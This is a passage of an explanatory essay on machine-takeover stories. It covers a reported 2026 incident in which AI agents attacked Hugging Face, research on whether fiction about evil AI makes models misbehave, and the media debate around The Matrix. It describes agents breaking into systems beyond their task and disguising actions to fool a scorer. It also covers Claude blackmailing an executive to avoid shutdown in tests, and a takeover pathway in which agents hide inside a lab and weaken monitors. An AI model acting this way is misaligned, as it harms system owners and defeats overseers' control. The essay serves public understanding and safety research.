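| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR didn't check these labels in detail, and an agent's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its behaviour. Still, nothing in the table resembles a grievance against humanity. Most of the hundreds of machines that joined forces against human property were trying to pass a test, although the attack looks at first like a scene from *The Matrix*.

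The misalignment model fits better, because OpenAI wanted the agents to solve the tasks, but they pursued a passing score by whatever means they could find. Two-thirds of the sample showed an interest in infrastructure or credentials, which are useful for many purposes, as instrumental convergence would predict.

The agents showed little sign of a survival instinct. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, often after deciding that they had no chance of passing. In the misalignment model, continued operation matters only if it serves a goal, so a system with nothing left to gain might well give it up. The model doesn't explain as well why agents helped others whose tasks were unrelated to their own. METR describes a general inclination to help "peers", which neither the model nor the two stories would have led anyone to expect.

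The agents were deceptive, but they rarely tried to deceive people. In about 7% of the records METR examined, agents had disguised some of their actions, apparently in small tests of a method for fooling the scorer. METR found only rare, weak signs that agents reasoned about how to hide from humans, though it may have missed subtler cases. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but continued anyway. One called it malicious and did not take part. At most six considered alerting a human, and none did.

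As in *Lain*, the trouble spread through a shared part of the network that people trusted, but no figure like Eiri was behind it. We can learn almost nothing about coups from the incident, but it does include a small example of the dependence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. METR's investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they left most of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable and which ran on one of OpenAI's own models.

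Gefter's conclusion now looks too strong, since nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. She could fairly reply that OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks and that they showed no will to live. Mitchell's warning in the same essay has held up better. She said AI systems with access to something as important as a bank account could do catastrophic harm even if they were only playing a role.

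Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, was much more alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay from August 2026, she writes that the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks agents will probably be able to establish a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company within six months. They could then bring in newer models and weaken the systems that monitor them, while the company and eventually governments came to depend on the agents.

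"More than halfway" describes a distance, for which there is no agreed scale. It isn't a probability, since each of the remaining steps could fail. But these steps are specific enough for AI companies to look for, starting with any agents still running when they should have stopped.

A commenter on Cotra's essay described almost exactly what the misalignment model predicts, but offered it as a simpler, less dramatic explanation than rogue agents. The commenter wondered whether the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and was communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator because those were useful ways to do it.

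## The claim that stories about evil AI make AI systems misbehave

As far as METR could tell, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. Some researchers suspect that other bad behaviour by AI systems comes from the stories people tell about AI. If they are right, films about machine takeover could make AI systems more dangerous even without changing any viewer's mind.

### How a story gets into a language model

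In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, a developer collects an enormous amount of writing, mostly from the internet, and trains the model to predict each next word. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right words more likely. The writing includes plot summaries, scripts and arguments between fans, so a model has to learn how stories usually go to predict it well. When an engineer in a film tells a computer that he is about to switch it off, the computer seldom accepts this. After training on many such scenes, a model will probably rate a threat or a trick as a more likely continuation than acceptance.

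In later training, developers use example conversations and rewards to turn this predictor into a helpful character, such as Anthropic's Claude. The worry is that this training can't cover every situation. In a situation it didn't cover, the model may fall back on pretraining and continue the scene the way such scenes usually go, even if it has no goals.

Plain statements about AI may influence a model's behavior as much as fictional scenes do. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a model trained on statements that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent makes Pangolin. When researchers told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. An essay predicting that AI will deceive its makers could therefore have the same effect as a film plot.

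In March 2025, Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, used the name "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the idea that training AI models on text about misaligned AI makes them less aligned. He later told Transformer that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. He had noticed that the misbehaviour researchers find in AI systems closely matches what people had already predicted online. Those people may simply have been right, researchers may find only what they look for, or the predictions may have helped to cause the behaviour.

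An early example from a real product involved research rather than fiction. Anthropic reported that during training, Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own published experiments, probably because the training text included transcripts from those experiments.

### What Anthropic claimed in May 2026

In 2025 Anthropic tested its models in invented dilemmas. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the best-known one, in which Claude Opus 4 monitors a fictional company's email and discovers that an executive about to shut it down is having an affair. Opus 4 blackmailed the executive up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, and models from other developers also misbehaved in similar tests.

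In May 2026, Anthropic explained Claude's blackmail attempts in three places, giving fiction a different weight in each. *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026) reports a post on X in which the company said it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The technical post, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), suggests that Claude treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story, and that it "most likely" learned what to expect of AI from science fiction. In the post for general readers, Anthropic attributes the blackmail to the pretrained model and to later training that failed to discourage it, without naming science fiction as the cause.

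Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the test the model acted on its own and could send email. Kutasov and colleagues think the model fell back on its pretraining because of this difference. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a related test when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude. We would expect this if safety training had shaped the Claude character more than the model's general idea of an AI.

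They then tried to change that general idea by training a model on 14 million tokens (about 10.5 million words) of new stories in which an AI behaves well. The stories were clearly fictional and weren't about blackmail, yet the model misbehaved significantly less than one trained without them. About 12,000 other stories described a character's reasoning and composure in difficult conversations. Adding these to other documents about good AI behaviour cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

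Kutasov and colleagues tried other kinds of text as well:

| Text added in training | Tokens | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios like the test, in which the AI doesn't misbehave | 30 million | 22% | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI also reasons about ethics | About 30 million | 22% | 3% |
| Chats in which the AI advises a person facing a dilemma | 3 million | 22% | About 1% |
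| Documents about Claude's "constitution", with some stories | Over 300 million | Over 60% | 25% |

The constitution states the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. The last row measures only blackmail, while the others average three tests, so the starting points differ. The constitution documents, combined with more emphasis on good stories, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

These results are good evidence that stories about well-behaved AI can help, but much weaker evidence that stories about evil AI caused the problem. The advice chats reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, but that doesn't show that a lack of such chats led Claude to blackmail. Anthropic reported no direct test, which would remove stories about evil AI from pretraining and leave everything else unchanged.

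Anthropic also says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. But it had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more than later models in situations unlike the test. The later models weren't trained on such scenarios, so their perfect scores are stronger evidence of good behavior. However, Anthropic had changed several parts of their training, so the scores can't show how much the stories contributed.

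### Adding and removing text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the missing experiment. The researchers trained models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each and varied only the text about AI. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which is small by current standards. One model saw almost no text about AI. Two others saw the usual text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. Each model then had to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios.

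| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, scenarios the documents covered | Misaligned choices, other scenarios | Covered scenarios, after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual amount | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Almost none | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Usual amount plus bad AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Usual amount plus good AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |

In the last column, the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

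Good examples made far more difference than bad ones. The extra documents about bad AI raised misaligned choices by only 6 points, and not at all in scenarios they didn't cover. After later training, the model that had seen these documents made better choices than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct.

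The effect was much larger when the researchers added the bad examples only towards the end of pretraining. Misaligned choices then rose to between 67% and 74%, and were still above 40% after later training. Discussion of old films is presumably scattered throughout pretraining, which is closer to the condition that had a small effect.

The experiment also doesn't separate fiction from other writing about AI. The filter removed documents that mentioned OpenAI or large language models as well as those that mentioned HAL 9000 or Skynet. The invented documents included research papers and news articles as well as science fiction passages and film summaries. Choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting. The researchers also couldn't repeat each run because of the cost of pretraining.

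Tice and colleagues separately tested fiction about good AI characters. They rewrote out-of-copyright books to include friendly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful AI companion, and used about 880 million tokens of these. They also tried nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous entity with an invented name. Both sets worked much less well than the documents about AI in high-stakes situations. The researchers suggest that fiction spends too many words on scenery and plot, or that their models were too small to apply its lessons elsewhere. Anthropic had more success, but with more capable models and with stories written to illustrate its constitution. Since so much fiction about friendly AI had so little effect on small models, it is doubtful that a few famous stories about evil AI do such models much harm.

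Stories can still strongly affect a model's behavior when researchers design them to. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people. In 100 of them, a helpful character starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with users who became rude, and in none with users who stayed polite. When trained without those 100 stories, the model gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

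None of these characters was an AI, so a developer who removed every evil robot from the training text would still leave plenty of vengeful humans for a model to copy. Models also copy some characters more than others. In a separate comparison, another model, Kimi-K2.6, was trained on stories and picked up a helpful character's odd habit about 50% of the time and a dismissive character's about 10% of the time. If fictional machines work the same way, HAL, which starts out as a helpful assistant, would be a worse influence than the Agents in *The Matrix*, who never help anyone. But these stories were artificial, and the models saw them in concentrated form after their normal training.

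Fiction may also make models behave better, since most stories have a hero as well as a villain. *The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) cites evidence that the storytelling in training text biases models towards helpful, cooperative roles.

### How long the lessons last

A small amount of later training can override what a model has learned from documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow a fair-minded charter instead of choosing the cheapest crew. They then gave it 8,192 practice examples in which both policies led to the same choice. When the policies later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the examples to favour the cheapest crew cut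 this to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation.

Rewards also weakened the effect. In a smaller model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34% when the model practiced by imitating examples, but by only 8% when it practiced with rewards. Baines and colleagues also cite an OpenAI study from March 2026 in which the effects of similar documents tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason at length.

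Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements survived training with rewards. The results may be compatible, because Anthropic rewarded harmless behaviour in that experiment, which pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. Rewards for finishing a task by any means might not push it that way.

If dark stories are as easy to override as the charter was, developers should usually be able to correct the stories' influence, but they would first have to notice which situations their training had missed.

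### Rewards, blame and the cost of censorship

A system rewarded for passing tests may learn to cheat without any story to copy. Researchers call this reward hacking, and in some experiments models that learned it became misaligned in other ways too. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a failed attempt to prevent this wider misalignment by training a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 documents (some 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Changing what a model reads about AI apparently doesn't always counter what it learns from rewards.

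A science fiction writer who commented on the Transformer article argued that instrumental convergence leads both fictional and real AI systems to resist shutdown. If so, the stories resemble the behaviour because their writers reasoned correctly about it, and removing the stories would do little to change it.

Kutasov and colleagues reject the idea that rewards caused the blackmail, partly because misbehaviour fell while they trained models with rewards. But they used a smaller model and tasks chosen to encourage harmlessness, so the result is weak evidence on whether rewards for other skills, such as coding, contributed to Claude 4's behaviour. They don't claim that their own remedy would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating.

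Other critics objected to where Anthropic placed the blame. Futurism accused the company of blaming the internet at large. IFLScience pointed out that it had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had used their work without permission. Novelists didn't put their books into Claude's training text, so Anthropic is poorly placed to blame them for the result. The message on X is open to this complaint, but the two longer posts are a reasonable answer to it, since they put much of the blame on gaps in Anthropic's own safety training.

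Removing dark stories about AI would also have drawbacks. The filter used by Tice and colleagues flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, including a news report on the ethics of military AI and a podcast transcript in which a guest speculated about war with another intelligent species. A filter this broad also removes safety research and warnings about real products. A model trained without examples of badly behaved AI may not recognise the behaviour it is supposed to avoid. In many of the documents that worked best, an AI considers the bad option and explains why it won't take it.

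Tice and colleagues therefore recommend adding good examples over deleting bad ones. Once they had added good examples, deleting bad ones brought little further benefit after later training. Adding the good examples lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. Developers could also keep the dark stories and label them as bad examples during training.

The best case for deleting material from training data concerns technical research. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues for filtering out discussions of the security measures that researchers use against AI systems. A misaligned system would then have to work out for itself how to evade them, and might make mistakes that expose it. This argument applies less to film scripts, since few contain information that would help a system evade those measures.

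### No test of *The Matrix* or *Lain*

None of these studies isolates the effect of *The Matrix* or *Serial Experiments Lain*, so there is no evidence that either has made an AI system behave better or worse. Tice and colleagues blocked 32 terms for fictional AI villains, but they did so all at once and also removed most other writing about AI, so their results can't show what any single film contributed.

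Someone could train two models that differ only in whether their training text mentions *The Matrix*. Each model of the size Tice and colleagues used costs about $35,000, so money wouldn't be the main obstacle. "Matrix" is also a common word in mathematics, so a crude filter would delete a lot of algebra. A more careful filter would still remove arguments about Descartes and the red pill along with the descriptions of hostile machines. The film is also such a small part of the training text that chance differences between two training runs could easily hide its effect.

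*Lain* would be harder still, because people have written less about it. A researcher using the series as training material would also have to decide whether Lain, who defies Eiri but rewrites everyone's memory, is a good or bad example.

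## Machine takeover films in the public debate of 2026

In 2026 journalists often used *The Matrix* to explain the behaviour of AI systems to the public, although nobody has tested whether the film affects that behaviour. They mentioned it most in September, when insiders at AI companies warned that the technology could kill everyone and President Donald Trump called such fears a hoax. Journalists in Brazil, India and the United States brought up the film that month.

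### The order of events

Journalists had used *The Matrix* and *Terminator 2* to discuss AI earlier in the year, but the events behind September's debate began in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Some people called 22 July "Skynet Day", after the AI system in the Terminator films, according to the Associated Press article *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (WTOP News, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic made similar announcements about a week apart. Anthropic's models had also escaped a test and got into real computer systems.

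On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the companies were "gambling with our lives" and that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reported the next morning that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet.

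That same week the Brazilian magazine Veja published *Quatro previsões do cinema sobre apocalipses causados pela Inteligência Artificial*, a list of four films about AI apocalypses with *The Matrix* at the top. The magazine said in the subheading that Coxon had endorsed science fiction, but it quoted nothing from him that mentions a film.

On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that weekend. Trump answered on 14 September with a series of posts, calling himself the "Hoax Buster" (quoted in Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*). India's Aaj Tak retold the plot of *The Matrix* the same day. On 20 September the American public broadcaster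 NPR played clips from the film in a discussion of films about killer AI.

In September, the film references came after the warnings. Nothing suggests that The Matrix (1999) caused the alarm, though it may have affected how people received the news.

### Warning people with films

People referred to films to warn, to dismiss a concern as science fiction, and to explain an unfamiliar idea. The purpose matters because people can use the same images of pods and robots to support opposite conclusions.

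NPR host Scott Detrow warned in the network's *Cineplexity* that James Cameron, the director of *The Terminator*, had already shown everyone what happens if AI gets too much power: "it will seize control of power and come to kill you." This is clearly fictional evidence, since Cameron invented the events in the film.

Detrow made a stronger point when discussing Coxon, who had told him that a rogue AI could "utterly dominate us". That reminded Detrow of *The Matrix* and Agent Smith's speech about how humans seize power and push other species aside. Humans have done that, so the argument doesn't depend on the film.

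Tim Coulson, an Oxford zoologist, also reasoned from the way humans treat animals. Writing in *The European*, he predicted that AI might slowly domesticate people. It would first make them dependent, then give them the jobs it couldn't do itself, perhaps including generating its electricity on exercise bikes. He concluded that *The Matrix* may be "at risk of becoming a documentary". The bikes have the same flaw as the film's human batteries. His point about dependence is better and resembles gradual disempowerment. But he assumes that AI will keep people alive because it will still need them, and the risk models give little reason to expect that.

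Some readers learned of Coulson's prediction from Hohmann's newsletter article *Oxford University professor predicts AI will 'enslave humanity like animals'*, which had a very different message. Hohmann thinks Hollywood plots reveal what a "Luciferian class" is planning, and he sees the people behind the machines as the real danger. Fear of machines and suspicion of hidden control can evidently go together.

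### Dismissing the danger

Trump is the most prominent politician to have dismissed the danger. "The robots will not be taking over," he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, in a phone call that Huang played on speakerphone to a conference audience. Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (2026) reports that Trump also said critics of AI were playing into the hands of people who didn't want it to succeed, possibly including China.

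He put the fear of AI in the same category as climate change and the Russia investigation, and didn't name a film. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) connects the posts to a theory, popular among Trump's allies in Silicon Valley, that somebody has manufactured the panic. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, blames a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". In this theory, as in the political version of the red pill, a hidden group deceives the public, and the panic doesn't come from Hollywood.

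Still, talking about robots helped Trump, because a robot uprising is much easier to laugh at than software that can break into computers. Coxon and Amodei had warned about such software, and OpenAI's agents had just broken into computers.

Will Roper, a former head of acquisition for the US Air Force who now runs an engineering company, dismissed fears of machine takeover more clearly while discussing *The Matrix*. In a film column that the newsletter IT Brew (2026) published on 30 April, he argued that people who fear a war with machines are personifying mathematics. An AI system, he said, takes a vector (a list of numbers) and sends it through "some house-of-mirrors mathematical space" to produce another. He thought AI was "not likely" to destroy humanity.

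That is a reasonable reply to anyone who expects resentful machines, but mathematics can still do damage, as it did three months later when AI agents attacked Hugging Face. Roper, who rejects the machines of *The Matrix*, partly concedes this. He describes something close to misalignment when he worries about computer viruses that improve themselves and fight back, and when he says that the mathematics in AI allows things its builders never intended.

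### Explaining an unfamiliar idea

Aaj Tak, a Hindi news channel, used The Matrix mainly as an explanatory example. Its article of 14 September begins with the warning from a former Anthropic researcher, then retells the plot at length, from Neo's choice of pills to the farming of humans. It includes the humans' attempt to darken the sky but leaves out the robots' peace offer and the truce. Near the end, it says that "real AI today is not in that state" (translated from Hindi) and that the current debate is mainly about controlling the development and misuse of more capable AI.

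Articles in Aaj Tak and Veja told readers more about *The Matrix* than about why Coxon, an AI researcher, had resigned. Aaj Tak wrote that the most frightening idea in the film is that the prisoners don't know they are prisoners. Coxon hadn't warned about that. His posts described systems that could soon "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources, and they didn't mention simulated worlds. Veja compared the film to a version of Plato's cave that people enter voluntarily as they come to depend on AI, although Cypher is the only character in the film who volunteers.

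A film reference explains more when the speaker borrows one feature of the film and says which one. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the US armed forces, spoke of "the Terminator conundrum", a memorable name for a problem that exists without the film. He meant that somebody might build machines able to make life-or-death decisions before people had agreed on rules for them.

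The science correspondent Geoff Brumfiel did something similar on NPR with *Ex Machina* (2014), in which a robot wins a young programmer's trust and leaves him locked in a building to die. Brumfiel said viewers realise at the end that they never knew what the robot was thinking. He compared this with the "zany" messages that the agents sent each other during the Hugging Face attack, and concluded that "you don't always know how these machines are going to behave". Although he used *Ex Machina* to explain the news, he doubted in the same conversation that a Terminator scenario was close, and complained that the human batteries in *The Matrix* make no sense thermodynamically.

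The Associated Press defended the practice in its article on Skynet Day, observing that for many people "a world with machines in charge can be hard to imagine" without films and books. Interviews with students in Budapest support this, since the students could describe bad futures more easily than good ones. But people who can imagine machine rule only through films will probably imagine it with a war, as the films do.

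NPR, Aaj Tak, Veja and the Skynet Day article do not mention *Serial Experiments Lain*, and no politician or researcher is known to have cited it in the September debate, though fans may well have done so among themselves. NPR could evoke *The Matrix* with a single line from Agent Smith, but a presenter who mentioned Masami Eiri would have to explain who he was. The omission is a pity in one respect, because Amodei's fear of a swarm taking over the internet is closer to the plot of *Lain* than to that of *The Matrix*, where machines keep people in pods.

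### James Cameron's three-year-old warning

James Cameron's best-known comment on AI, "I warned you guys in 1984, and you didn't listen," circulated widely in 2026. The Argentine channel Canal 26's *James Cameron, director de Terminator* (2026), published on 16 September, is built around the quote and presents him as having just warned the world again. ABC News' *AI might be watching you* (2026), a 26 July Associated Press list of AI films, reports that he said it "recently".

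Cameron said it in July 2023, in an interview with the Canadian network CTV. BGR's *Avatar Director James Cameron's Prediction About AI Is Terrifying* gives the date and describes the line as a joke he made before turning serious. In the Associated Press list, the phrase "said recently" links to a *Variety* article from 2023. The list also mentions actors on strike, as they were that summer, so the agency may have reused old text. The agency's Skynet Day article from the same week dates his remarks correctly.

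The mistake makes an old quotation look like a new expression of alarm. A count of such articles, used to measure concern about AI in 2026, would partly reflect an interview from three years earlier.

The joke has also overshadowed what Cameron said next. He considered the weaponisation of AI the biggest danger, because rival countries would race to build it and computers might then fight a battle too fast for anyone to stop. In this scenario, people arm the machines and lose control of the war even if the machines never rebel. In a 2024 video, however, he called "the Skynet problem" an "actual thing", so he seems to take the danger of a machine rebellion seriously as well.

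The Associated Press thinks *The Terminator* was probably not a warning in the first place, and repeats the legend that Cameron got the idea from a fever dream. Roberts (2026), in *James Cameron Wrote The Greatest Anti-AI Scene In Movie History*, argues that Hollywood, including Cameron, should heed the warning in *Terminator 2*.

### What the polls can show

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll of Americans, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In a poll of 8 October by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% of adults said that AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both parties said too fast.

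Neither figure measures how many people expect a machine takeover. People can be somewhat concerned about an event they think unlikely, and they might say AI is developing too fast because they are afraid of losing their jobs. The 73% also can't be compared with the 19% who ticked "take over the world" in the 2020 survey by Nader and colleagues to show that the fear has grown, because the newer question asked how people felt about a possibility and the 2020 question asked them to pick AI's abilities from a list.

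The polls can't show that films caused the concern either. A national percentage doesn't compare people who know the films with people who don't, and almost every American adult knows *The Terminator*. *The Matrix* had also been available for 27 years, so it can't by itself explain a sudden change in public mood.

There are several other possible causes. Two leading companies had admitted within about a week that their systems had broken into other people's computers. Insiders then issued warnings. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that researchers had been issuing dire warnings for years, but none had frightened so many people so quickly. Coxon's message came from somebody who had built these systems. The profile credits AI safety organisations with spreading it, while his critics see a coordinated campaign for regulation that would favour the biggest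 companies.

Personal experience with AI may also shape people's expectations. A Stanford University study cited by the Associated Press found that nearly 53% of the world's population had adopted generative AI within three years. Using it might worry someone who sees a chatbot do their job, or reassure someone who, like Brumfiel, asks it about the dog.

None of these can be the whole explanation, because Americans were uneasy long before 2026. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* reviews earlier surveys of the public and notes that concern consistently outweighed excitement, although many people chose "equally concerned and excited" when pollsters offered that option. Decades of films and of news about automation may both have contributed to this older unease.

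Films could also have made people more willing to believe Coxon's warning. The published percentages do not test this. A pollster who had surveyed a panel in August could have surveyed the same people again in late September and checked whether concern rose more among those who knew the films well, though this would have been an imperfect test.

### Do takeover stories crowd out present harms?

Critics have complained for years that takeover stories distract people from harm that AI is already doing, such as discrimination and misinformation. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, raised a broader version of this worry in *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), written by Cave, Dihal, Singler and others. The report warned that exaggerated hopes and fears, together with too much emphasis on humanlike robots, could lead to a misinformed debate and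 affect research, funding and regulation.

Researchers interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 study, had similar complaints about science fiction. One observed that a risk isn't the greatest just because stories about superintelligence make it easy to talk about. In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial told people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI was doing harm today, and said that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

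*Big bang, low bar* replies to *Nature* with the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to study takeover even if it is improbable, but it doesn't show whether talking about takeover distracts anyone.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the complaint that talk of existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe, distracts from AI's current harms. Critics say such talk creates hype and attracts investment. The paper offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development then made people worry. Even if the talk did create hype, critics would still have to show that the hype reduced efforts against current harms. The paper accepts that some distraction is possible when a speaker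 discusses only imaginary future systems and openly plays down the problems of existing ones.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint directly. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

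If existential risk crowds out present harms, people who read about it should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does. These are the main effects of the existential-risk headlines, in points on each scale:

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
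| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it happened | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks an effect that is still statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, which matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. A dash means they report no such result.

The headlines made existential harm seem more possible, although the effect was weaker when the question was repeated in Study 3 on a ten-point scale. The only sign that they distracted people from immediate harms came from Study 2, where people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less. That result narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = .051), and there was a small difference in the opposite direction in Study 3, which was larger. The simple average of the two results is a fall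 of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so any distraction is probably slight.

In every group, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because existential harms could end humanity. Some may have been reluctant to imagine the worst outcomes, or may have used the scale to express general worry.

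These participants read headlines and didn't watch anything, so *The Matrix* might affect people differently. They also answered straight away. Above all, people filling in rating scales can worry more about everything at once, but newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time. In their September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues accept the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but think that existential risk could still displace other subjects from the political agenda, research budgets or regulation.

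A film can change an agenda by reaching one influential viewer. President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* (1983) the week it came out. In the film, a teenager hacks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan asked military leaders how realistic this was, and they told him it wasn't far-fetched. A film about a future catastrophe had drawn attention to an existing weakness, and according to the Associated Press list of AI films, this led to early security measures for government computers.

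The Skynet Day article similarly moved from the Terminator to Gospel and Lavender, AI systems that Israel has used to suggest targets. It reported that Lavender ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. The takeover imagery drew readers' attention to a present harm, but it was somewhat inaccurate and may lead them to forget to ask which people were responsible. Skynet starts its war on its own, whereas officers decided to use Lavender, and the Israeli military says that analysts check each target independently.

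Trump's posts suggest a different way for takeover talk to hurt the discussion of present harms. He dismissed the idea that AI would take over the world or destroy humanity as a hoax, included "all other things bad" in the same hoax, and defended data centres as well. Someone who has persuaded an audience that AI won't take over may find it easier to dismiss complaints about electricity bills.
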